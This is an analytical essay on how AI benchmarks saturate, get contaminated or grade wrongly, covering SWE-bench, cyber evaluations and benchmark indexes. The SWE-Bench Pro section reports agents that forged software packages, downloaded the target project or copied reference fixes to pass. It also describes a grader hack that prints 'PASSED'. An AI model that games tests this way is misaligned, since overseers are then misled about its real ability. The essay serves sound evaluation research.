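Hugging Face started its leaderboard in 2023 after its researchers tried to compare several published models and could reproduce almost none of the scores. Developers seldom released their test code, and most used whatever prompts and settings suited their model. The leaderboard ran every model on the same questions, in the same order, with one frozen version of EleutherAI's harness. The leaderboard had scored about 7,500 models by June 2024, when the company replaced all the tests and explained why in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*.

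Models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, so these tests were close to saturated. GSM8K and TruthfulQA were contaminated because some developers had included them in their instruction-training data. MMLU also had wrong answers in its key.

Hugging Face listed another GSM8K problem as an error, but it was really a format mismatch. The harness ended a model's reply at the first colon, presumably to keep completion models from inventing another question. A chatty model that began "Let's work through this step by step:" lost the rest of its answer. Several models from the developer 01.AI scored zero on GSM8K for this reason, then got decent scores on the much harder MATH problems in the new set.

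The new tests were MMLU-Pro, GPQA, the hardest MATH problems, BIG-Bench Hard, MuSR (a set of long reasoning puzzles), and IFEval (which checks whether a model follows instructions such as including a certain keyword). Hugging Face also added chat templates to the harness and rescaled the scores so that random guessing scores zero.

The rescaling can change a ranking. Suppose model A scores 0 on a test with written answers and 52 on a test with two options per question, while model B scores 10 and 40. A has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. But guessing gets 50 on the two-option test, so neither score there is evidence of knowledge. After rescaling, with scores below chance counted as zero, A gets 4 and B gets 0 on that test, and B has the higher average, 5 to 2.

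The new leaderboard still ranked completion models and chat models together, and the interface still affected their scores. On GPQA, Llama 3 70B scored 19.67 as a completion model but only 4.92, barely above chance, as a chat model. Hugging Face asked whether instruction training had damaged the model's expert knowledge. Another possible cause is that the harness compared option probabilities, which often don't match what a chat model would write. Some chat models also did much worse on MATH than the completion models they came from, and Hugging Face suspected they were too wordy for a test with a strict output format. IFEval favored chat models. The average score therefore depended partly on how many tests suited each kind of model.

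Hugging Face closed the leaderboard in March 2025. It had evaluated more than 11,000 models by then, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page. A staff member who posts as burtenshaw called it "completed, retired, dead" and recommended leaderboards run by other groups, including Chatbot Arena, where people judge models by using them, and GAIA, which tests agents. burtenshaw wrote that sharing the work across the community was more sustainable than relying on one company to evaluate every model. A user objected that the leaderboard only needed new questions every few months, and that the alternatives mostly covered the big providers' models. burtenshaw didn't mention saturation or contamination, so the closure isn't evidence that the second set of tests had failed.

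### From single patches to SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the real fix, and has to write a patch. Hidden tests then check whether the patch fixes the bug without breaking anything else.

In early attempts, a search step selected relevant files and the model wrote its patch in one go. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the tasks, with an early harness of this kind. With an agent harness called CodeR, GPT-4 solved 28.3%, so the change of interface had made a nearly impossible test informative.

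OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well models could work autonomously, and found that the scores understated the models' ability. In one task, the reported bug was that a setting called `copy` had no effect. The hidden test required a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had settled on in a discussion the model was not given.

OpenAI had 93 Python developers check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people rating each one. They flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject correct solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of its three raters reported a serious problem, a rule it acknowledged was probably too strict. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

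GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified, each time with the best open-source harness. Part of the rise came from Verified's easier tasks. Fewer than 10% of them would take an engineer more than an hour, compared with about 22% in the original. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that faulty grading had understated the model's ability. OpenAI also warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks, since they were public.

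### Why OpenAI dropped Verified

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by flaws in the test. The company audited the 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

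The auditors found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks they reviewed. In 35.5% of all reviewed tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required a particular implementation. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the bug report, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked for work that wasn't in the task description. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

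The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose from those a strong model tended to fail. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI's selection also made the audit good at finding tests that were too strict but poor at finding ones that were too lenient, which other researchers have shown are also common in Verified.

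If nobody could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above what the leading models scored. But 83.6% was not a strict limit, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the setting was added to the software around version 4.1 or 4.2.

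Contamination and faulty grading therefore interacted. Memorizing the original fix helps a model little on a fair task that it could have solved anyway, but it may be the only way to pass a task with a narrow test. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months. GPT-5.2 may have passed some of them through lucky guesses, so the 6.2 points don't measure how much contamination raised its score.

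For more direct evidence, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details they could only have remembered. GPT-5.2 reproduced the key lines of one fix after seeing a fragment of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from the original code. Gemini 3 Flash gave the old and new versions of a line when the prompt contained only a task's identifier. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have leaked them, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

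These examples show that models from three developers had been trained on at least some of the tasks. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model had memorized, so the examples can't show which model benefited most from that training. The probe would be harder to repeat on recent Claude models because it sometimes relied on prefilling.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The interface had little to do with the withdrawal. Agents were still the right kind of system for the tasks, although an upgraded harness could raise their scores.

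### SWE-bench Pro

The public set of Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, and the fixes often span several files. CAIS switched its public dashboard from SWE-bench Verified to Pro as models approached the ceiling on Verified. OpenAI tested Pro for contamination and found fewer and milder cases than on Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

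The best score on Pro then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported another audit and retracted the recommendation, which was less than five months old. OpenAI's agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of the tasks (27.4%) broken. Engineers who reviewed the same suspect tasks judged 249 (34.1%) broken.

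An outsider's audit of the whole set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI also counted tasks as broken when their tests were too weak, which makes a task easier to pass. Without those tasks, OpenAI's two figures fall to about 23% and 25%, which is closer to the audit's result.

Weak tests and looked-up answers both help explain how models could score 80% on a benchmark with so many broken tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some models were copying fixes from the projects' histories.

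In October 2026, Scale AI and Reflection AI released a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, described in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). While working on it, they found that one frontier model had copied the reference fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them. The 114 it failed to solve account for 15.6 points on the 731-task set, close to the 14-point drop Cursor measured when it cut off retrieval for Claude Opus 4.8.

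The team used AI agents to look for faults and 23 engineers to judge what they found, which took 404 hours. If the instructions left out something the tests required, the engineers added it to the instructions. They did not rewrite a test to match the instructions, because that would have changed what the benchmark measures. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the real fix, then had to solve the task from the new instructions alone. Tasks that needed better tests were mostly discarded. The table counts each task once, under its main fault:

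| Fault | Usual effect on scores | Tasks repaired | Tasks discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | Lowers | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Lowers | 10 | 5 |
| Grading software or test environment is faulty | Lowers | 228 | 19 |
| Instructions give away the solution | Raises | 18 | 4 |
| Tests don't properly check the change | Raises | 1 | 33 |
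| Miscellaneous | Varies | 15 | 6 |

Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). This doesn't mean 66% of the old grades were wrong, because most of the 228 repairs in the third row only adjusted grading files, for instance to run the relevant tests instead of a project's entire test suite. Without that row and the miscellaneous one, 212 tasks (29%) remain, close to OpenAI's estimate.

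The change of interface mattered more here than it had for Verified. The original harness ran its tests in the same environment the agent had used. That would be safe if a model only submitted a patch, but an agent with a command line can change other parts of the environment. Dan and colleagues showed that a script could get full marks without fixing anything by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". Real agents did something similar on a smaller scale. Gemini, Opus 5 and the open-weight model Inkling sometimes forged a software package they couldn't download, and their work passed in the old environment.

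V2 applies each patch to a fresh copy of the project and grades it there. It also blocks all network traffic except the connection to the model. Before this, 32 of 642 Opus 5 runs had contacted code-hosting sites, and 25 had downloaded the project they were supposed to repair.

The repaired benchmark has 642 tasks, plus a "Hard" selection of 51 of them. These six of the eleven systems show the range:

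| Model and harness | All 642 tasks (%) | Hard tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 99.1 | 92.2 |
| Kimi K3 in mini-swe-agent | 97.5 | 88.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 96.9 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in mini-swe-agent | 94.9 | 58.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 in mini-swe-agent | 87.2 | 52.9 |

The two strongest systems fail fewer than 1% of the tasks, and Opus 5 fails only four. Correct grading is part of the reason. In one task, the instructions didn't say that an application's name should appear without its ".app" ending, and no system passed. Once the instructions said so, all five systems that tried the task passed. Memory may also have helped, because the projects and their fixes are older than the models, and blocking the network doesn't stop a model from recalling its training data.

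Repairing Pro therefore revealed that the best systems had little room left to improve their scores. Yet these results score about 0.47 on the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues, which counts as only moderate saturation, because the fifth-best system trails the best by 3.8 points. V2 can still distinguish between weaker or cheaper systems. Dan and colleagues also suggest using it to check new versions of a coding agent for regressions, since a failure on a task that every recent system solves is worth investigating.

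Scores on the Hard selection are much more spread out, partly because of how its tasks were chosen. A task qualified if at least two of five model families had failed it, so low scores are expected. The selection also has too few tasks to separate the top four systems.

### Hacking tests in safety decisions

A coding benchmark that no longer separates models inconveniences customers. The problem is more serious when developers use a benchmark to judge how dangerous a model might be, because they may lose evidence they need for a decision. Developers usually test hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, such as those in Cybench. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes on its models, show how quickly these tests stopped being useful.

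In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on Cybench and on challenges in web security, cryptography, attacks on remote software, reverse engineering and networks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reported in February that the model had "saturated all of our current cyber evaluations" and that the company could no longer use them to track progress.

The word "all" slightly overstated the results. Opus 4.6 solved every web, reverse-engineering and network challenge, but only 16 of the 18 cryptography challenges and 5 of the 7 that involved attacking remote software. It scored 66% on CyberGym, which tests whether an agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. On Cybench, it averaged 93% for a single attempt, compared with 79% for Opus 4.5.

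The scoring rule made saturation come sooner. Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts. A model with only a 10% chance on each attempt passes such a challenge with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{30} \approx 0.96$$

This rule makes sense for a safety test because an attacker can try again, but it lets a model reach 100% while failing most of the time.

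In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved each of the 35 Cybench challenges it tried on all ten attempts. Anthropic called the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative" about frontier models. It also found that its grading had marked some successful answers wrong, making earlier scores somewhat too low. Saturation was the main reason the benchmark had become less informative. CAISI had found little contamination on Cybench, and the interface hardly changed because the challenges had been agent tests from the start.

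Tests were becoming obsolete just as quickly outside Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, who said his company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025, his team considered the benchmarks "useless". Slater sells automated attack testing, so he has a reason to promote his agents, but his complaint fits Anthropic's results.

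### What replaced the hacking tests

Anthropic shifted its testing towards real software. Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6, so scores on that test could still rise. The company also built a new test from Firefox 147, an outdated version of the web browser. The agent gets crashes from 50 categories and has to turn one into an attack that runs its own code. The test leaves out some of the browser's defences, so success doesn't mean the agent could break into an ordinary user's computer.

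Mythos Preview did far better than earlier models, but almost all of its successes relied on the same two bugs. A set of 250 runs can therefore provide much less information than a reader would expect from its size. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos Preview still performed best. In all, it could exploit four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably.

Outside testers used simulated networks in which an agent has to link several attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on another that simulated industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

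According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, many of the benchmarks that outsiders first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were near their ceilings, which could hide a large difference in the ability to develop attacks. The difference became clear on two newer tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

### When a test no longer rules a danger out

Anthropic described its challenges in attacking remote software as "rule-out" tests. The reasoning was that a model needs these skills to carry out serious attacks, so a model that fails is probably not dangerous. A pass doesn't prove the opposite, because serious attacks need other skills too. Let $D$ mean that the model is dangerous. Bayes' rule gives the odds of danger after a pass:

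$$\frac{P(D \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{not } D \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid D)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } D)}$$

Suppose every dangerous model passes a test. If only 10% of harmless models also pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by ten and should cause alarm. If 95% of harmless models pass, it multiplies those odds by only 1.05. A developer whose model passes such a saturated test learns almost nothing about whether the model is dangerous, and no longer gets the reassurance that a failure used to give.

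The score still shows that the model has at least the skills the test requires, and evaluators can still use the test to clear a much weaker model. Failures on harder tests, such as Mythos Preview's failure on the industrial network, provide some new reassurance. But Anthropic noted that the model's results in the outside tests kept improving up to the limit on how much text it could process. A failure at that limit doesn't rule out success at a higher one.

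A developer can also act as if the danger were present. Anthropic's safety policy sets no formal threshold for hacking ability, so saturated benchmarks didn't trigger any particular measure. After the Opus 4.6 results, the company added safeguards against misuse, and it restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners who would use it to secure software. The stronger evidence for that restriction was that the model had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and developed working attacks for many of them. Saturated benchmarks alone couldn't have justified the restriction.

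The same thing happened to Anthropic's tests of whether a model could automate AI research. Opus 4.6 passed most of them, and Anthropic wrote that they were "no longer useful as rule-out evidence". By the time of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had stopped running them and relied mainly on its staff's experience of using the model, along with trends across many benchmarks and a review by the outside evaluator METR. It also introduced CoBench, in which a model has to find the causes of real problems that Anthropic's engineers had solved. The company believes that a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%, so for now a lower score is evidence that a model can't replace them. Staff can notice things that a fixed test misses, but outsiders can't easily check their judgement.

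Faulty grading is especially risky when a low score is treated as reassurance. One of Anthropic's thresholds for autonomous work used the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that would take an engineer more than an hour. A model crossed it by solving more than half of them, or 22.5, on average. Opus 4.6 averaged 21.24. OpenAI published its audit of Verified in the same month. If three of the 45 tasks had tests that rejected every correct solution, the threshold for the other 42 would have been 21, and Opus 4.6 would have crossed it. This would have made no practical difference in this case, because Anthropic already applied the safeguards tied to that threshold.

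### Withdrawals announced by interested parties

The organisations that gave these accounts had a stake in them. When OpenAI dropped Verified, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 80.0% and Anthropic's two latest Opus models scored 80.8% and 80.9%. The difference is too small to mean much, and OpenAI also had a reason to defend the benchmark, having built it. The tasks are public, so anyone can check the faulty tests OpenAI described, but its judgement that higher scores no longer reflected better programming is harder to check without the full contamination results.

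The people behind Pro V2 have the opposite interest, because they benefit if Pro stays in use. Scale AI created Pro, and one of V2's lead authors also worked on the original. Anthropic designs, runs and grades many of its own safety tests. Declaring them saturated leaves more of the decision to its own staff, and calling a model too capable for general release can also serve as advertising. For Mythos Preview, however, Epoch AI concluded from its combined index of cyber benchmarks that the jump in ability was real.

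Public withdrawals are also a biased sample, since a developer can leave an unflattering benchmark out of its next report. An announcement that lists several faults rarely shows how much each one mattered. Rerunning the test with one fault removed gives a better estimate of its effect. Dan and colleagues cite another group's repair of Pro, which blocked the sites where agents had been finding fixes. After the repair, 186 of one model's passes became failures, and 15 of its failures became passes.

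## What developers report and why old tests remain

Few benchmarks get a public withdrawal. More often, developers quietly stop including a test in the reports they publish with new models, or they keep including it after it has ceased to separate the leaders. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, collected scores from the technical reports of 117 models that came out between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They found 416 candidate benchmarks and kept the 158 that had scores from at least three models. Nine of them show the range:

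| Benchmark | Models with a reported score (of 117) | Headroom |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 74 | 0.16 |
| AIME 2025 | 61 | 0.12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 56 | 0.63 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47 | 0.17 |
| MMLU | 21 | 0.12 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 14 | 0.45 |
| GSM8K | 10 | 0.09 |
| AIME 2026 | 6 | 0.06 |
| HumanEval | 4 | 0.17 |

AIME is an annual mathematics contest for American school students, and HumanEval tests the ability to write short Python functions. Headroom is roughly the share of points that models still miss.

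By 2025 most developers had dropped GSM8K and HumanEval, but lack of headroom can't be the only reason. AIME 2025 had less headroom than HumanEval, and 15 times as many models had a score on it. (The comparison is rough, because the four models with HumanEval scores may be weaker than the 61 with AIME scores, which would make HumanEval look harder than it is.)

### What the health index measures

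Zhu and colleagues combine three components, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Discrimination, $S_{\text{Disc}}$, measures how far apart the models' scores are. It combines the share of model pairs that differ by more than 2% of the observed range with the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Anti-saturation, $S_{\text{AS}}$, is the headroom in the table. Current scores, weighted towards stronger models, determine 80% of it, and a projection 30 days ahead determines the rest. Impact, $S_{\text{Imp}}$, measures how many models have a reported score, again giving stronger models more weight. The index is

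$$\text{BHI} = 0.326\,S_{\text{Disc}} + 0.357\,S_{\text{AS}} + 0.316\,S_{\text{Imp}}$$

The weights come from a statistical procedure that favours components that vary widely and overlap little with the others.

Humanity's Last Exam ranks first with an index of 0.68. AIME 2025 ranks 16th of 158 despite its small headroom because many developers report it. If its impact score were as low as HumanEval's, its index would drop from 0.49 to 0.31 and it would rank about 95th. A high rank can reflect popularity more than remaining usefulness, so it helps to look at the three components separately when using the index to choose a test.

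### Do saturated tests fade?

Zhu and colleagues compared seven tests that researchers widely regard as saturated, including MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and HellaSwag, with five that they call the active frontier, including Humanity's Last Exam and the web-browsing test BrowseComp. The saturated tests had become less common in recent reports on frontier models, while the active ones remained. But the active tests were defined as those still appearing in recent frontier reports, so their continued use is true by definition. The decline of the saturated tests is better evidence, although replacement by a stronger successor was one reason for classifying a test as saturated.

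Across all 158 benchmarks, the number of models with a score had almost no relation to headroom (a correlation of −0.03). Developers may still drop saturated tests, but this effect could be offset because hard new tests take time to gain users and popular tests lose headroom as models improve. The sample also excludes any test that nearly everyone had abandoned before 2025, because it would not have had the three scores needed for inclusion. The safest reading is that developers eventually abandon saturated tests, but many tests stay in reports for a long time with little headroom left.

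Some tests stay in use because new editions replace old ones. Developers had reported AIME 2024 scores for 33 models, AIME 2025 scores for 61 and AIME 2026 scores for six by the end of April. Each edition's new questions protect against memorised answers, but the contest is no harder than before, so switching to the latest edition doesn't solve saturation. The six models with AIME 2026 scores already averaged about 94%.

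MMLU also survives through its variants. Only 21 models had a score on the original, but 47 had one on MMLU-Pro and 17 on MMMLU, which translates the questions into other languages. MMMLU's headroom score is 0.11, slightly below MMLU's 0.12, so translation added no headroom for the models that developers tested on it.

### The tests on which Indian models do best

The models that still have MMLU scores are not a random sample. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, compared published scores for Indian models with those for four leading models: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. They collected the scores in August 2026. The table shows the best published result in each group:

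| Benchmark | Best of the four leading models (%) | Best Indian model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | none published | 98.6 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | none published | 92.7 |
| HumanEval | none published | 92.1 |
| MMLU | none published | 90.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 91.6 | 81.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.1 | 78.7 |
| BrowseComp | 91.2 | 49.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.7 | 11.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 79.2 | none published |
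| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8 | none published |

Every Indian score in the table belongs to one of two models from Sarvam AI. The table has no scores from leading models on the four tests where the Sarvam models score above 90%. Where both Indian and leading models have scores, the gap grows from about 10 points on MMLU-Pro to more than 53 on Humanity's Last Exam. A reader who saw only the first four rows might think the Indian models had nearly caught up.

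Agarwal and Jain also warn against treating a missing score as evidence that a model lacks an ability. Ten of the twelve organisations that the Indian government supports through its foundation-model programme had published no scores in the areas Agarwal and Jain surveyed. The warning is correct, because an organisation may not have run the test, may have kept the result private, or may not have a finished model. It is also convenient for Agarwal, who is a senior official at an Indian government agency.

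The study also shows that old tests gain new users when they are translated. The developers of PARAM-2, another Indian model, report results on Hindi versions of MMLU and HellaSwag and an Indian-language version of ARC-Challenge. These versions can be useful even though the English originals are saturated, because a model that can state a fact in English may fail to state it in Hindi. The translations also keep the original format and any mistakes the translators did not correct.

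### SWE-bench Verified after OpenAI dropped it

OpenAI's withdrawal from SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 is a test of whether a public announcement changes what other developers do. OpenAI had built and audited the benchmark and named a replacement, so other developers had strong reasons to follow.

At least some developers seem to have kept reporting SWE-bench Verified at first. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) takes benchmarks from the release reports of five models that came out in March and April: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7. It includes only those that appeared in at least two of the five reports. The final list has the 500-task version of SWE-bench, and the paper describes merging two spellings of "SWE-bench Verified" into one entry. The only other source was a set of papers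 from a 2025 conference, and Verified dates from 2024, which suggests that at least two of the five reports still gave a Verified score. If OpenAI kept to its decision to stop reporting Verified, those reports came from other companies.

These models came out within about two months of the announcement, so their developers may have run the tests before it. The selection also doesn't identify which reports included Verified. By August, Agarwal and Jain's comparison of coding ability used SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench and left Verified out, but Agarwal and Jain chose the benchmarks themselves, so the omission doesn't show that developers had stopped reporting Verified. The evidence suggests only that OpenAI's announcement did not immediately end the use of Verified elsewhere. A count of each developer's reports that included Verified before and after February would be a much better test.

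Other developers could also reasonably have doubted that the replacement, Pro, was better than Verified. Wang and colleagues had an AI agent inspect the task files of both benchmarks, and it found major faults in 21 of Verified's 500 tasks (4%) and 85 of Pro's 731 (12%). This method misses some faults that appear only when an agent attempts a task. It also doesn't test whether a model has memorised the fix, and memorisation was half of OpenAI's case against Verified. But a developer who cared mainly about fair grading had no clear reason to prefer Pro. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro within five months.

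### Why developers keep reporting old tests

Developers seldom explain why they include a test in a report or leave it out. Researchers have documented that benchmarks lack retirement notices, but most other explanations for why old tests remain are inferred from the pattern of published scores.

**Nobody has the job of retiring a benchmark.** *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public database of information about 635 benchmarks. It has a field for whether a benchmark is still maintained, out of use or superseded, but that field was empty for all 635, partly because it is new and voluntary. Still, someone who looks up GSM8K there will find no warning, because the site leaves out the status line when the field is empty.

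An organisation that retires a test can't make others stop using it. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation infrastructure as a public good, which everyone needs but no single organisation has enough incentive to build. The paper is about a shared format for results, but the same reasoning probably applies to retiring tests. An organisation that audits a benchmark and announces its faults spends time and invites suspicion about its motives, while everyone who uses benchmarks gets the benefit. This explains why nothing stops developers from using an old test, though not why they want to.

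**Old tests can give flattering scores.** The Indian results fit this explanation. The highest scores are on tests that the leading developers have abandoned, and no Indian developer published a result on any of the four harder coding tests in the comparison. Agarwal and Jain write that developers in general publish the benchmarks that show their own models' strengths. But Sarvam published its 11.2% on Humanity's Last Exam and its 49.5% on BrowseComp, both far behind the leaders, which a company interested only in looking good would have left out. The wish to look good may influence which tests developers choose, but it's impossible to tell from these data how much.

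**Old tests are cheap and easy to run.** A multiple-choice question needs one short reply, whereas a single run of ARC-AGI-3 can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Evaluators can also add many old tests to a report with little extra work by using shared software such as HELM or EleutherAI's harness. Cost probably matters less to the richest companies. In Zhu and colleagues' sample, 57 models had a score on SWE-bench and 36 had one on BrowseComp, both of which require an agent to work through many steps. If a smaller developer reports high scores on short coding exercises and none on long software repairs, it could be avoiding the cost of the longer tests or leaving out unflattering results. Readers can't tell which from the published scores alone.

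**Old tests allow comparison with earlier models.** When a new benchmark appears, no older model has a score on it. A developer can run older models on it, but only while someone still offers access to them. After that, an old test may be the only one on which both a new model and an older one have scores.

The motive is sensible, but the resulting comparisons are often unsound. Reuel and colleagues examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the limit on reply length. In 94 of the 181 cases where more than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. When a developer places a new score beside one from a 2024 report, the difference may be due as much to the harnesses as to the models.

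**Reviewers expect familiar tests.** In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani and colleagues argued that research communities settle on favourite benchmarks and that reviewers then press authors to report results on them. An author who leaves out a standard dataset risks rejection or a request for more experiments, but loses almost nothing by including one too many. This explanation is plausible for academic papers but applies less directly to the release reports that Zhu and colleagues counted, because companies publish those without peer review. Customers and journalists may create similar pressure by asking how a new model compares on a test they know, but that is conjecture.

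### What a saturated test is still good for

Keeping old tests is partly justified, because a test that can't rank the leading models can still be useful for other purposes, such as regression testing. This means checking that a change to a model or its software hasn't broken something that used to work. Zhu and colleagues recommend keeping saturated benchmarks as basic sanity checks of this kind.

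Easy tests are good at detecting faults in the interface. Suppose a new version of a chat template spoils one reply in 20, whatever the question. On a 500-question test where the model used to score 97%, its score falls to about 92%, a drop of 3.4 standard errors that the developer will notice. On a harder test of the same length where the model used to score 50%, its score falls to 47.5%, a drop of only 0.8 standard errors that looks like chance. The new failures are difficult to see on the harder test because the model was already failing half the questions for other reasons.

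The harder test is better at detecting a gradual loss of ability, though, so a developer who wants to catch both kinds of fault needs both kinds of test.

Old tests can also distinguish between weaker, cheaper models. Among the ten models with a GSM8K score in Zhu and colleagues' sample, the 10th and 90th percentiles were 13.7 points apart, nearly the same as the 14.4 points for the 47 models with an MMLU-Pro score. GSM8K is therefore still unsaturated for some of its users. A company choosing a small model to run on a phone may learn more from it than from Humanity's Last Exam, on which every candidate might score close to zero. Old tests also remain useful for completion models, because developers still score these models by log-likelihood during training.

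A third use is to measure progress over several years. To do this, researchers have to connect a test that was informative in 2021 with one that is informative now, even though few models have meaningful scores on both.

### Putting old and new tests on one scale

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index makes that connection by applying the formula that Hofmann and colleagues use for single questions to whole benchmarks. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$, as a fraction, is

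$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores together. A benchmark doesn't have to cover every model, as long as enough benchmarks have models in common. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, so the index has no natural zero and its designers have to fix the scale by convention.

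A small example shows how the overlap works. Three tests each have a slope of 1, and the difficulty of the first is set to 0. An old model scores 73% on the first test, so its capability is 1. It scores 27% on the second, so that test's difficulty is 2. A new model scores 73% on the second test, so its capability is 3, and 50% on the third, so that test's difficulty is also 3. The old model never took the third test, but the formula predicts it would score about 12%.

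The scale depends on the second test. If developers had stopped using it before the new model came out, only the first test would connect the old model to the third test, and the new model nearly saturates the first test. A new model that scores 95% on the first test would get a capability of 2.9, and one that scores 99% would get 4.6. A few errors in the answer key could cause that four-percentage-point difference, which would move the estimate by almost as much as the entire gap between the old and new models.

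For long-run trends, running a saturated test adds little information about the newest models. The most useful scores come when a test is hard for old models and not yet easy for new ones. A research group that wants a continuous record should run several generations of models on each new test while it still can.

Zhu and colleagues needed a capability estimate too, to decide which models count as strong, and they used a simpler method. They start with $W$, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins against every other model with a score on the same benchmark. They then adjust it for $n$, the number of benchmarks on which the model has a score, out of $N$ in all:

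$$\theta = W \left( \frac{\ln(1+n)}{\ln(1+N)} \right)^{1/4}$$

To avoid circularity, they leave out the benchmark they are assessing. But a win over a weak model counts as much as a win over a strong one, so a model with scores only on tests no longer reported for the leading models can look better than it is. The adjustment also favours developers who publish more. With the same share of wins, a model with scores on 50 of 157 benchmarks gets a capability 22% higher than one with scores on five. Epoch AI's formula avoids the first problem by estimating how hard each test is. Both methods will still overestimate models whose developers publish only their better results.

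Epoch AI's approach also makes the strong assumption that one number per model is enough. The formula predicts that a model with a higher $C_m$ will score higher on every test with a positive slope. Newer and larger models tend to score higher on most benchmarks, so a single number can describe overall progress reasonably well, but it can't show that a model is unusually good at mathematics and poor at using a browser.

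A change of interface can break the assumption even when the questions stay the same. On Berriche and colleagues' cybersecurity questions, Gemma-4 scored well above Qwen3.6 by token probability and well below it by pattern matching. If an index treated these as two benchmarks, no single capability score for each model could fit both results. A scale that runs from MMLU in 2021 to agent tests in 2026 also compares scores across interfaces, because the early scores come from completion models choosing among letters and the late ones from agents with tools. The scale would show only the growth of one ability only if the linking tests had measurement invariance, meaning that they measured that ability in the same way for each kind of model. Otherwise, part of the rise may come from better harnesses, access to tools or a format that suits newer models.

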